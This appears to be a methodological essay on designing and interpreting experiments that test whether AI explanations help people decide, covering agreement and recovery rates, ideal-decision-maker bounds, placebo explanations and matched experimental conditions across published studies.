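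A researcher who includes the fourth condition should therefore measure the leakage, for example by asking a few extra participants to guess the score from the explanation alone. When Hase and colleagues measure how well explanations help an observer predict a model, they calculate the improvement separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, then average the two results with equal weight. Doing the same in a staged experiment would be informative, but explanations are not randomly assigned to leak, and those that do may belong to the easier cases.

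### Splitting accuracy by whether the AI is right

Accuracy combines two behaviours that an explanation can push in opposite directions. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of the cases. In those cases a participant is right if they give the AI's answer, and the share of times they do so is their *agreement with correct AI*. In the remaining share, 1 − *a*, they are right only if they reject the AI's answer and find the correct one. The share of times they manage this is their *recovery from AI error*. Weighting each rate by how often it applies gives:

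Accuracy = *a* × agreement with correct AI + (1 − *a*) × recovery from AI error

If *a* is the same in both conditions, subtracting the score condition from the explanation condition gives:

Explanation effect = *a* × change in agreement + (1 − *a*) × change in recovery

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an explanation makes the AI more persuasive, so that people agree with it 90% of the time when it is right, up from 80%, but recover from its errors 30% of the time, down from 50%.

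| AI accuracy | Accuracy with score | Accuracy with score and explanation | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 84% | +7 points |
| 67% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 60% | −5 points |

The explanation changes people's behaviour in the same way in every row, but it helps when the AI is usually right and does harm when the AI is often wrong. In practice, people might become more suspicious of an AI that often errs, which would change the two rates. Still, the table shows that an effect measured with a 90% accurate model may not hold for a weaker one.

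Real data show the same two opposing effects. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. Everyone saw the AI's verdict, some with a written explanation. Of the two groups that saw a single overall verdict, the group with the explanation agreed with correct AI more often (71.9% against 67.8%) but recovered from AI error less often (40.0% against 43.8%). The gain in agreement added 3.1 points to accuracy and the loss in recovery subtracted 1 point, so accuracy was about 2 points higher with the explanation, at 63.9%. If the AI had been right less than 48% of the time, the same two changes would have lowered accuracy.

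Across all four groups, explanations significantly increased both accuracy and agreement with correct AI, while the fall in recovery was small enough to be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. In a two-choice task, anything that makes people follow the AI more often, equally for right and wrong advice, raises accuracy as long as the AI is right more than half the time. Even a bigger font might have this effect. Better judgement would show up as a rise in either agreement with correct AI or recovery, without a matching fall in the other.

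The overall rate at which people follow the AI can't replace the two rates, because it doesn't determine how often people are right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. These people are right every time if they reject exactly the wrong advice, but only a third of the time if they reject only correct advice. The range of possible accuracy narrows as people follow the AI more. For people who follow it 90% of the time, the paper gives a range of 43.3% to 77.7%, but this looks like a mistake. Rejecting a tenth of the advice can move their accuracy at most ten points from the AI's 66.7%, so the range should be 56.7% to 76.7%.

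Cohen and colleagues report both rates for their puzzle and law-test experiments. On the visual puzzles, participants shown written explanations often agreed with the AI when it was correct and recovered from its errors less often than with any other display, although the differences between displays were not statistically significant.

A person with good judgement can still have low recovery, because the rates rely on hindsight. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible, but a person who does so will have zero recovery on the rare cases where it errs. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to separate bad luck from bad choices. They take the cases where the person's own answer differs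 from the AI's, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but on the best occasions. The difference in their performance is the loss from following the AI on the wrong cases. If the ideal decision-maker can also choose how often to follow the AI, any further gain is the loss from relying on it too much or too little. The method requires people to answer each case on their own before they see the AI's answer.

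### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

An experiment with professionals is expensive, so it's useful to know beforehand whether an explanation could help much. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, show how to estimate this from past cases with known outcomes. They first define the decision by listing the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the payoff for each combination of the two. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing has a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.5.

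They then imagine an ideal Bayesian decision-maker who knows how often every combination of information and disease occurs, works out the probability of disease from what is on the screen, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. V is the average payoff this decision-maker achieves with a given set of information. Since no one can do better on average with the same information, V is an upper limit on the average payoff of real people.

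Their central proposition is that an explanation computed from the case data and the model's prediction is worth nothing to the ideal decision-maker:

V(D, S, E) = V(D, S)

The proof rests on the fact that the explanation contains nothing that was not already there. Once you know the data and the score, the explanation is fixed, so seeing it cannot change the probability of disease:

P(disease | data, score, explanation) = P(disease | data, score)

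If the probability is the same, the best action and its average payoff are the same too. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. Information produced from a source without looking at the true state can't be worth more than that source in any decision. You can compute the explanation from the data and score, and you can get back to the data and score by ignoring the explanation, so the data and score are worth exactly the same with or without it. This also holds for explanation methods that use random sampling, such as LIME, because random noise carries no information about the patient.

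By the same reasoning, the score also adds nothing if the decision-maker sees everything the model uses, so V(D, S) = V(D). An ideal anaesthetist who saw all the model's inputs would do equally well in all three conditions of a staged experiment. Any score effect or explanation effect in that case arises because real people do not get everything they could out of the data.

### Three values to compare

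The *theoretical value* is the most anyone could gain from the case data. It equals V(D) minus the best payoff from treating every case alike. Suppose that a quarter of patients have a 90% chance of disease, the rest have a 10% chance, and the data show which group a patient is in. (The percentages are invented, and the payoffs come from the biopsy example.) Without the data, the best policy is to order no biopsies, for an expected payoff of 0.50. With the data, it is to order biopsies only for the high-risk group, for an expected payoff of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.60. The theoretical value is therefore 0.10. It depends only on the decision and the data, so it is the same for every explanation method. If it is tiny, there is no point in testing any explanation on this task.

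The *human-complementary value* is the part of that gain that people do not already achieve. To estimate it, researchers collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how well the ideal decision-maker could do from those decisions alone. Suppose doctors who see the data and the score order biopsies for half of the high-risk patients and for nobody else. Their decisions yield an average of 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the ideal decision-maker could not improve on this by seeing only the doctors' choices. The human-complementary value is 0.60 − 0.55 = 0.05.

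The *behavioural value* is another name for the explanation effect, the difference the explanation actually makes to people's average payoff. If the doctors' payoff rose from 0.55 to 0.57, the behavioural value would be 0.02, or 40% of the gain that was still possible. A researcher who knew only the 0.02 could not tell whether the explanation had achieved nearly all of the possible gain or only a small part of it.

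The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who makes the same decision in every case. Guo, Ustun and Hullman think this suggests the task was badly designed, since telling participants the base rate might have helped as much.

Estimating the limits is hard when the data are images or text. No two X-rays are identical, so a decision-maker who had memorised the answer for every past case would appear to predict the disease perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman group similar cases together and choose the grouping that gives the highest payoff without doing noticeably worse on new cases. This gives a limit for someone who sees only which group a case belongs to. A person looking at the original X-ray may see more and exceed that limit, so the researchers advise giving participants the same simplified information.

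### A chest X-ray example and a simulated audit

Guo, Ustun and Hullman tried the method on hospital records and chest X-rays. The state was whether the patient had heart dysfunction, judged by two blood tests, and the payoffs were the same as in the biopsy example. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff without any data, which suggests that explanations could improve decisions.

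They also calculated how much the ideal decision-maker could gain from the explanation alone. The most similar past case offered a larger gain than LIME or SHAP, whether its prediction was the same as the current patient's or different. But every explanation offered much less than the data, so a doctor would still have to study the patient's record and X-ray to come near the best possible performance.

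The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. The researchers produced a yes or no for each patient by applying a fixed rule to eight findings in radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart. If doctors had made these decisions, the value would mean that they used almost none of the available information. But a radiologist writing a report is not deciding on a biopsy, and a rule based on eight findings discards much of what the radiologist wrote. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it's poor evidence about how much doctors miss.

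A second demonstration is from AI auditing, where researchers look inside a model for signs of a problem in its training. Guo, Ustun and Hullman trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The judge saw a text and a model's continuation of it, and had to decide which of the two models had written the continuation. The explanations described one to five patterns in the model's internal activity. These patterns came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into simpler features.

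The judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five features respectively. The ideal decision-maker gained nothing more after the third feature, and the judge's accuracy remained far below the limit even with five. The paper calls this gain the behavioural value, but the judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for human auditors, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. Human auditors might find the descriptions either more useful or less useful than Qwen3-14B did.

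The researchers also reanalysed two published text experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in which real people had made the decisions.

The human-complementary value may help researchers design explanations as well as decide whether to test them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, adapted SHAP to highlight features that carry information people had missed in their own decisions. In an online experiment with separate groups, people who saw this display alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation.

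### What the proposition leaves open

The proposition assumes an ideal decision-maker, so explanations could still help real people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two ways an explanation could help someone with limited reasoning. Some people perceive the data imperfectly. A fraud analyst with dozens of fields to read may overlook a mismatched address, and a short list of important features could draw attention to it with little extra effort. Other people judge the probabilities well but choose inconsistently, perhaps because they are short of time. They could use the explanation to estimate whether the model is right, for example by checking whether it relies on features they also consider important, and follow the model when it seems reliable.

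Both routes require some knowledge of the subject. A person who knows neither how the features relate to fraud nor how often the model errs cannot judge whether a list of features is a good reason. The display would have to give that person something directly useful, such as the probability that the model is right.

The proposition also doesn't cover displays that bring in new evidence. If a fact-checking system retrieves a document the reader hasn't seen, the document can change even an ideal reader's mind. The same is true if an explanation mentions a feature that the model used but that wasn't on the data-only screen. The measured effect of the explanation would then include the value of the extra data.

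The audit arguably falls outside the proposition too. In the audit, the unknown is which model produced the text, and two models may produce the same text through different internal activity. A description of that activity can therefore provide evidence that a person could not have computed from the text.

### Do explanations have to make the answer checkable?

Fok and Weld offer a simpler test of whether an explanation could help, which is to ask whether it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is a maze. If the AI's answer is only that a path exists from the entrance to the exit, a person who doubts it has to solve the maze. But if the AI also draws the path, the person can check it in seconds, accept it if it is valid, and spend effort only on the mazes where the AI has failed. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

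Feature attributions rarely allow such a check. A system may wrongly call a film review positive and highlight words of praise that do appear in it, even though the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible. That explanation is plausible despite the wrong answer. A poor explanation can also lead people to reject a correct answer. Even a path through a maze gives only partial help. An invalid path doesn't prove that there is no valid one, and a valid path to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest.

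Under the accuracy formula, people who can always tell whether the AI is right may still have low accuracy, because they have to find the correct answer themselves when it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two such people working with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Both agree with the AI whenever it is right. When it is wrong, one finds the correct answer 80% of the time and the other 50%, so their overall accuracies are 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

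Their evidence is a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with the AI did not do better than both in 21 of the other 24 tasks. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation.

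The pattern is striking, but it is much harder for a person working with an AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone than it is for an explanation to have a positive effect. In Lai and Tan's experiment, adding the heatmap raised people's accuracy by more than ten percentage points over showing the label, but the result is still listed as a failure in the table because the model alone was right 87% of the time. Fok and Weld also classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion.

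Guo, Ustun and Hullman reply that verification is not necessary. In their view, verification matters only when the explanation itself reveals the true state, and an explanation can also help by changing how people use their other information. For example, a sign that the model is unreliable doesn't confirm any particular answer, but it may lead a doctor to trust an observation that the model could not take into account.

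The reply is logically correct, but it contradicts less of Fok and Weld's argument than it seems to. They accept that verification comes in degrees and that an explanation can expose a serious flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But they claim that such cases are rare in practice, and a proof about what is possible can't show whether that is true.

Agreement and recovery can help distinguish the two accounts from plain persuasion. An explanation that lets people check answers, or shows them when the model is unreliable, should raise recovery from AI error without reducing agreement with correct AI, while one that merely persuades should raise agreement and lower recovery. With the label and heatmap, Lai and Tan's participants followed the model on 78.7% of reviews and were right on 72.5%. The model was 87% accurate, so they followed about 79% of its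 correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones. They could hardly tell correct labels from wrong ones, so most of their accuracy came from often following a model that was usually right.

### Simulated users as a cheap screen

Researchers can also test explanations on a machine learning model before they recruit people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a model on the same information that participants in each condition would see and have it make the same decision. If this simulated user does better with one type of explanation than with another, that type contains more usable information. The method doesn't try to imitate how people think.

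Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, compared simulated users with the fraud analysts in the follow-up experiment. They trained a separate simulated user for each display on 1,000 payments and tested it on the 500 that the analysts had judged with that display. The table gives Percent Dollar Regret for both. The analysts' figure with the score alone is slightly higher than the 8.9% in the original paper, probably because the researchers processed the data slightly differently.

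| Display | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Data and score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the simulation nor the experiment found a reliable difference between the displays, and Martin and colleagues conclude from this that the two matched. This is weak evidence, because the uncertainty is large (the 90% interval for the simulated user without an explanation runs from 4.7% to 12.7%) and two imprecise studies will often both find no reliable difference. The simulated users had lower regret with TreeInterpreter and SHAP than with the score alone, while the analysts had higher regret with both.

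There is also a theoretical reason to expect no difference. The simulated users had the full payment data and the score, and an ideal learner gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. A simulated user that learns from only 1,000 payments may still benefit, but the better it learns, the less an explanation can help it. Such simulations could therefore show no benefit from an explanation that would help a busy person find the right field.

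LIME had the highest regret for both the simulated user and the analysts, but this agreement may reflect harder payments rather than a success for the method. Each display had its own set of payments, and the fraud model alone also did worst on LIME's set, with a regret of 16.4% compared with 13.3% on the score-only set. The difference in payments is also a reason not to attribute the analysts' high regret in the original experiment to LIME.

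Martin and colleagues checked how well the simulated user's output predicted which individual payments an analyst would call fraudulent. Its accuracy was modest, with an AUC between 0.68 and 0.73 depending on the explanation (guessing gives 0.5). The fraud model's own score predicted the analysts' decisions about as well, so the simulation gave little insight into how the analysts thought.

Simulated users may be more useful for finding new displays to test. Martin and colleagues removed the payment data, leaving only the score and the six features in the explanation. Regret hardly changed with TreeInterpreter, at 7.2%, but rose significantly with LIME, from 10.3% to 15.2%. This suggests that analysts might save time with a much shorter TreeInterpreter display. But in interviews the analysts said that when a payment is legitimate, they consider all its features similarly important, so they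 might not accept a screen that hides most of them. Only an experiment with analysts could show whether they would decide as well with the shorter display.

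## Building conditions that differ in one respect

The explanation effect includes the effect of every difference between the score screen and the explanation screen, and adding an explanation rarely changes only one thing. The explanation may show how confident the model is, or come from a different model that makes better predictions. It gives people more to read, so they may spend longer on the case. It may also change the screen layout, add facts people didn't have, or make the model's answer more persuasive than a label alone would. Any of these can change decisions even if the reasons in the explanation are worthless.

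### What the score condition shows

A score can be a bare label ("fake"), a label with a probability for that case ("fake, 63% likely"), or a label with the model's overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is the same for every case, so people can use it to decide how often to follow the model, but not which predictions to follow. A probability varies from case to case, so it can also help people spot the predictions most likely to be wrong.

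Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment with genuine and fake hotel reviews shows how much the choice matters. One group saw the model's label with two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another saw the label with a true statement that the model was about 87% accurate.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review and label | 61.9% |
| Review, label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
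| Review, label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Review, label and stated accuracy | 74.6% |

If the score is the bare label, the score effect is 10.8 points and the explanation effect of the heatmap is almost the same, at 10.6 points. If the score is the label with the stated accuracy, the score effect is 23.5 points. We don't know what the heatmap would have added in that case, because no group saw the label, the stated accuracy and the heatmap together. Subtracting 74.6 from 72.5 doesn't give that effect, because the heatmap group did not see the stated accuracy.

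Lai and Tan also told some participants that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, without changing its predictions. Even the groups told 50% followed the model significantly more often than people who saw no accuracy figure, although 50% is chance level on a two-way choice and gave them no reason to follow it. The wording of the figure also mattered. When the researchers added that 50% "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10 points less often, and their accuracy fell by about 7 points, to roughly that of people shown only the predicted label.

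In the safest design, the score condition shows whatever people would see at work without explanations, and the explanation condition adds the explanation and changes nothing else. If a hospital's system displays a probability, an experiment whose score condition shows only a label will probably overstate what explanations would add at that hospital.

### Showing the confidence in both conditions

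Many explanations reveal the model's confidence. A list of reasons that all point to fraud suggests a confident model, while a mixed list suggests doubt. If the score condition shows only a label, any benefit from knowing the confidence will count as a benefit of the explanation. Experimenters can avoid this by showing the confidence in both conditions, as the 2026 fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* did.

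An earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), used the model's recommendation and confidence as its control. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 LSAT questions. Each condition had about 100 people. In most earlier experiments the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people copy it would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people working alone in a pilot were right on 85% to 87%. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 65% for the AI and 67% for people.

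For the reviews, one version of the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. Another also highlighted those that supported the opposite answer, in a second colour. An "adaptive" version used the second colour only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%.

The adaptive version shows why the control needed to include the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews with one colour but only 18 of the 25 with two, so seven of its eight mistakes were on two-colour reviews. Someone could therefore have used the second colour as a sign that the AI was more likely to be wrong, without reading the highlighted words. But everyone with AI support in this experiment could already see the confidence, so the colours added little new information.

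On the beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks over the control, which showed only the recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations that supported only the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, they improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on books easy to spot, and everyone learned after each review whether they had been right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less.

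Some participants used the confidence figure. In a coded sample of their descriptions of how they had worked, 22% mentioned it, and the share was similar with and without explanations. One participant wrote of the AI, which was called Marvin, "If Marvin was above 85% confidence, I took his word for it." No group saw the AI's label without its confidence, so we can't tell how much of the 7-point gain on beer reviews came from each.

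### One reanalysis, two baselines

In their 2025 work on ideal decision-makers, Guo and colleagues reanalysed both experiments and estimated, in percentage points, how much each explanation changed people's accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 | 3 to 10 |
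| Book reviews | AI's answer only | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Both answers | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Book reviews | Adaptive | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Adaptive, written by a person | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | AI's answer only | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Both answers | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Beer reviews | Adaptive | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Adaptive, written by a person | 0 | −1 to 1 |

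Guo and colleagues define the baseline as the case and the AI's prediction without an explanation, but the two experiments showed the prediction differently. The hotel figures match a baseline that shows only the predicted label (72.5 − 61.9 = 10.6 and 69.7 − 61.9 = 7.8). The beer figures match a baseline that shows both the label and the AI's confidence (88 − 89 = −1). If the baseline were people working alone, the effect of the same beer explanation would be +6.

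Guo and colleagues explain the different results by how much useful information people were missing. Participants who judged hotel reviews with only the label did little better than chance, so an explanation could add a lot. Those who judged beer and book reviews were already doing well, and their decisions already reflected almost all the useful information in the explanations. This is plausible, but the stronger control could also account for part of the difference. A heatmap might have added less than 10 points if the hotel participants had also seen the model's confidence. Following the AI more often also helped with the hotel reviews because the AI judged them far better than people did.

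### Placebo explanations

A *placebo explanation* with random or irrelevant content, like the two in the fraud follow-up, controls for the effect of merely having reasons on the screen. According to MIT Media Lab's *deceptive ai systems*, earlier research on such "placebic" information found that even poor explanations significantly influence what people do.

Adding a placebo condition splits the explanation effect in two. Write P for the placebo:

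Explanation effect = [M(D, S, P) − M(D, S)] + [M(D, S, E) − M(D, S, P)]

The first bracket is the effect of showing something that looks like an explanation, and the second is the effect of the explanation's content.

Lai and Tan's placebo was a heatmap that shaded ten randomly chosen words. In the reanalysis, it raised accuracy by 7 points over the label alone, while the real heatmap raised it by 10. About two-thirds of the real heatmap's effect therefore did not depend on which words it shaded. The remaining 3 points are uncertain because the two intervals overlap widely.

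Lai and Tan nevertheless concluded that the genuine heatmap gave people useful information "beyond 'the placebo effect'". Participants followed the model on 78.7% of reviews with the genuine heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, a significant difference. But with the genuine heatmap, they followed wrong labels almost as often as correct ones (about 74% against 79%). If accuracy with the random heatmap was about 69%, participants who saw it followed roughly 67% of wrong labels and 74% of correct ones. The genuine heatmap therefore made people follow both kinds of label more often, as a more convincing display would.

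A good placebo has the same length, colours and position as the real explanation. For a feature attribution, researchers can keep the display and shuffle which features it lists. For a written explanation, they can use a text of equal length that repeats facts about the case without connecting them to the prediction.

If participants notice that the content is nonsense, they may ignore it, and the placebo will underestimate the effect of having an explanation on the screen. The fraud analysts rated their information as worse with placebos, so at least some of them probably noticed. Random content can also mislead people and lower their accuracy. A real explanation would look useful if it were compared only with a harmful placebo, so an experiment with a placebo still needs the score condition.

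### The same predictions in a different tone

Researchers sometimes compare a model that gives reasons with one that doesn't. If the first is also more accurate, people will do better with it even if they never read the reasons. The model and its predictions therefore have to be the same in both conditions. This is harder with language models, because asking for a different kind of explanation can also change the answer.

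Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its predictions about students and workers in three ways: plainly, in "a persuasive style", and in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". Each person's facts were the same in all three prompts, but the predictions differed for 2 of 58 workers and 3 of 58 students. The researchers dropped these cases, so everyone who judged a given person saw the same prediction.

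Even a few such cases could matter. Before the researchers removed them, GPT-4o was right on 75.9% of workers with the plain prompt and 72.4% with the persuasive prompts. Suppose people agree with the AI 80% of the time when it is right and answer correctly 50% of the time when it is wrong. The 3.5-point difference in the AI's accuracy would then change people's accuracy by 3.5 × (0.80 − 0.50), or about 1 point, which is the size of several effects in the reanalysis.

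Each combination of display and dataset had 40 participants, who each made 20 decisions. The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Instead, accuracy was similar with every display (p = 0.44), and people followed the AI most with the neutral explanations (p = 0.03 against the AI's prediction alone). The increase with the persuasive style was close to significant, and the rate of following the AI fell with the extreme style.

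Each group had 80 people. In the group shown only the prediction, 24 people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 25 in the group given neutral explanations, 18 in the group given persuasive ones and 19 in the group given extreme ones. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The extreme explanations differed from the neutral ones in more than strength. In the paper's example, GPT-4o predicts that a manager who works 28 hours a week earns more than $108,000. The neutral text describes these hours as less than full-time, while the extreme one calls them "a strategic choice" and opens with "Ladies and gentlemen". Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that the exaggerated and manipulative language makes this an impure test of persuasion. If people followed the AI less with these texts than with the neutral ones, bad arguments or an odd style may have put them off.

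The neutral-explanation and prediction-only conditions differ in more ways. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could not answer until it was complete. A 200-word explanation took about 12 seconds to appear, with a quarter-second pause before about one word in four. Participants who saw only the prediction could answer at once. Those who saw an explanation may have followed the prediction more often because of the reasons it gave, the presence of a fluent text, or the wait. A placebo text of the same length, shown at the same speed, would help separate these possible causes.

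GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues also gave the prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences between the three styles, but they did not test the new texts on people.

### A common format

Explanations also differ in how they look. Bansal and colleagues compared highlights chosen by an algorithm with highlights chosen by one of the researchers, keeping the AI's predictions and confidence the same. But the algorithm marked several short phrases in a review, while the researcher marked a single passage for each answer. If one type had led to better decisions, the reason could have been either the choice of words or the tidier layout, but accuracy did not differ significantly.

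The position of the explanation may also matter. Participants more often said they had started from the AI's suggestion in the sentiment tasks, where the highlights were in the review itself. In the LSAT task, where the AI's answer and reasons were in a separate panel on the right, participants more often said they had used the AI to check an answer they had already reached. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive. But a researcher who compares highlights with a written explanation in a side panel may be measuring the effect of the panel.

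Marusich and colleagues checked that their three explanation styles had similar word counts and reading levels, but they did not make the layout uniform. In the paper's examples about the manager, the neutral explanation is a numbered list and the persuasive ones are continuous prose.

A common format means the same box in the same place, with the same type size, colours and approximate length. Some explanations, such as a heatmap and a paragraph of text, can't share a format. Each then needs its own placebo, or the researcher should describe the result as a comparison of two displays rather than of two kinds of reasons.

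### New evidence and bundled displays

If a display gives people a document they haven't seen before, along with the AI's verdict and argument, any improvement may come from the document alone. The control condition shows the document without the verdict or argument.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. A separate AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

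Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people. The researchers therefore proposed letting the AI decide the other sentences and leaving these 280 to people. They used the 280 to measure how well different kinds of help worked.

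The study compared ten separate groups with an average of 72 raters each. One group had no AI help but could search the web. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the evidence with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", two complete AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

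Only the search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy over no help, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results without the quotations and 64.9% with the debate. (A figure caption gives 69.3% for no help, but only 67.3% fits the separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.)

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
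|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper's text does not give the last figure, but it follows from the other two and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. Compared with no help, the reasoning and verdict display added 8.9 points to overall accuracy through the cases where the AI was right and subtracted about 6.5 points through those where it was wrong. The evidence display added 4.8 points through the cases where the AI was right and 1 point through the others. Jain and colleagues suggest that the search results and quotations may still be useful, and even correct, when the verdict is wrong.

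Raters who saw everything were right 84% of the time when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they were significantly less accurate than people with no help. The same was true of raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence. The displayed confidence was 62% or lower on all of these sentences, and a tutorial had warned raters that the AI made mistakes, but as in Lai and Tan's experiment, people still followed the AI when the number was low.

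Raters who saw the evidence alone were significantly more accurate than those who saw the verdict and confidence or the debate, but not significantly more accurate than those who saw the full display. The experiment clearly shows that reasoning and a verdict together made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong. The full display might still be better on easier sentences. If the AI were right 90% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, raters would be right about 82% of the time with the reasoning and verdict, compared with 78% with the evidence alone.

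The groups with AI help also read an extra warning to be critical of the AI, rated how helpful it was, and spent longer on each sentence than the unaided group. The group that saw only search results helps to rule out these differences as the cause of the improvement. It had the same warning and rating question and took the longest, yet its accuracy was almost the same as the unaided group's. This makes the selected quotations the most likely cause, although the 4.6-point difference between the group that saw them and the search-results group was not itself significant.

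Later results were weaker. When the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy, raters scored 72.4% with the evidence and 68.9% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more practice and scored 74.1% without help on the 280 sentences. The evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

Practice may also have affected the paper's main result for people and AI combined. The researchers used the AI's judgment for sentences on which it was confident and the majority vote of several raters for the rest. Accuracy was 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence. But the unaided ratings came from the first round, and many of the raters who later saw the evidence may have taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed. In the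 later round, when both groups worked in the same period, accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with those who saw the evidence.

### Comparing two screens

Testing every combination of elements quickly becomes expensive. Three elements that can each be on or off make eight screens, and five make 32. A researcher can usually avoid this by making the two screens as similar as possible, then adding a condition only for a difference that they can't remove or want to measure. Before recruiting anyone, it helps to put the two screens side by side and check the following:

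1. Do both show the same facts about the case? If the explanation mentions a fact that the other screen omits, add it there or remove it from the explanation.
2. Do both show the same prediction from the same model for every case? Drop any case on which the predictions differ.
3. Do both show the same probability, confidence or stated accuracy, in the same words? If the explanation reveals the confidence, show it on the score screen too.
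4. Does the explanation bring in documents, quotations or similar cases? Add a condition that shows them without the AI's reasoning or verdict.
5. Does one screen take longer to read, or make people wait before they can answer? Add a placebo of the same length and make the wait equal.
6. Are the position, colours, type size and layout the same? Use one template for all the explanations being compared.
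7. Is one text more forceful or more fluent than the other? Keep the tone neutral, or vary it in a separate condition while the facts and the prediction stay the same.
8. Do both groups get the same instructions, warnings, practice cases, feedback, questions and pay? These may not appear on the screen being compared, but they can change decisions as much as anything that does.
9. Do both groups work in the same period and with the same amount of experience? A control group from an earlier round can't replace a new one.

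## Assigning a separate group to each condition

The simplest way to ensure that participants in every condition have the same experience is to assign them at random to separate groups, one for each condition. Each participant then sees only one display. People still improve with practice and tire towards the end, but this happens in every group, so it doesn't favour any one display. In the fraud experiments, every analyst used the displays in the same order, which mixed any effect of practice or fatigue with the effect of the display. Separate groups can also judge the same cases, because no participant will remember a case from an earlier condition.

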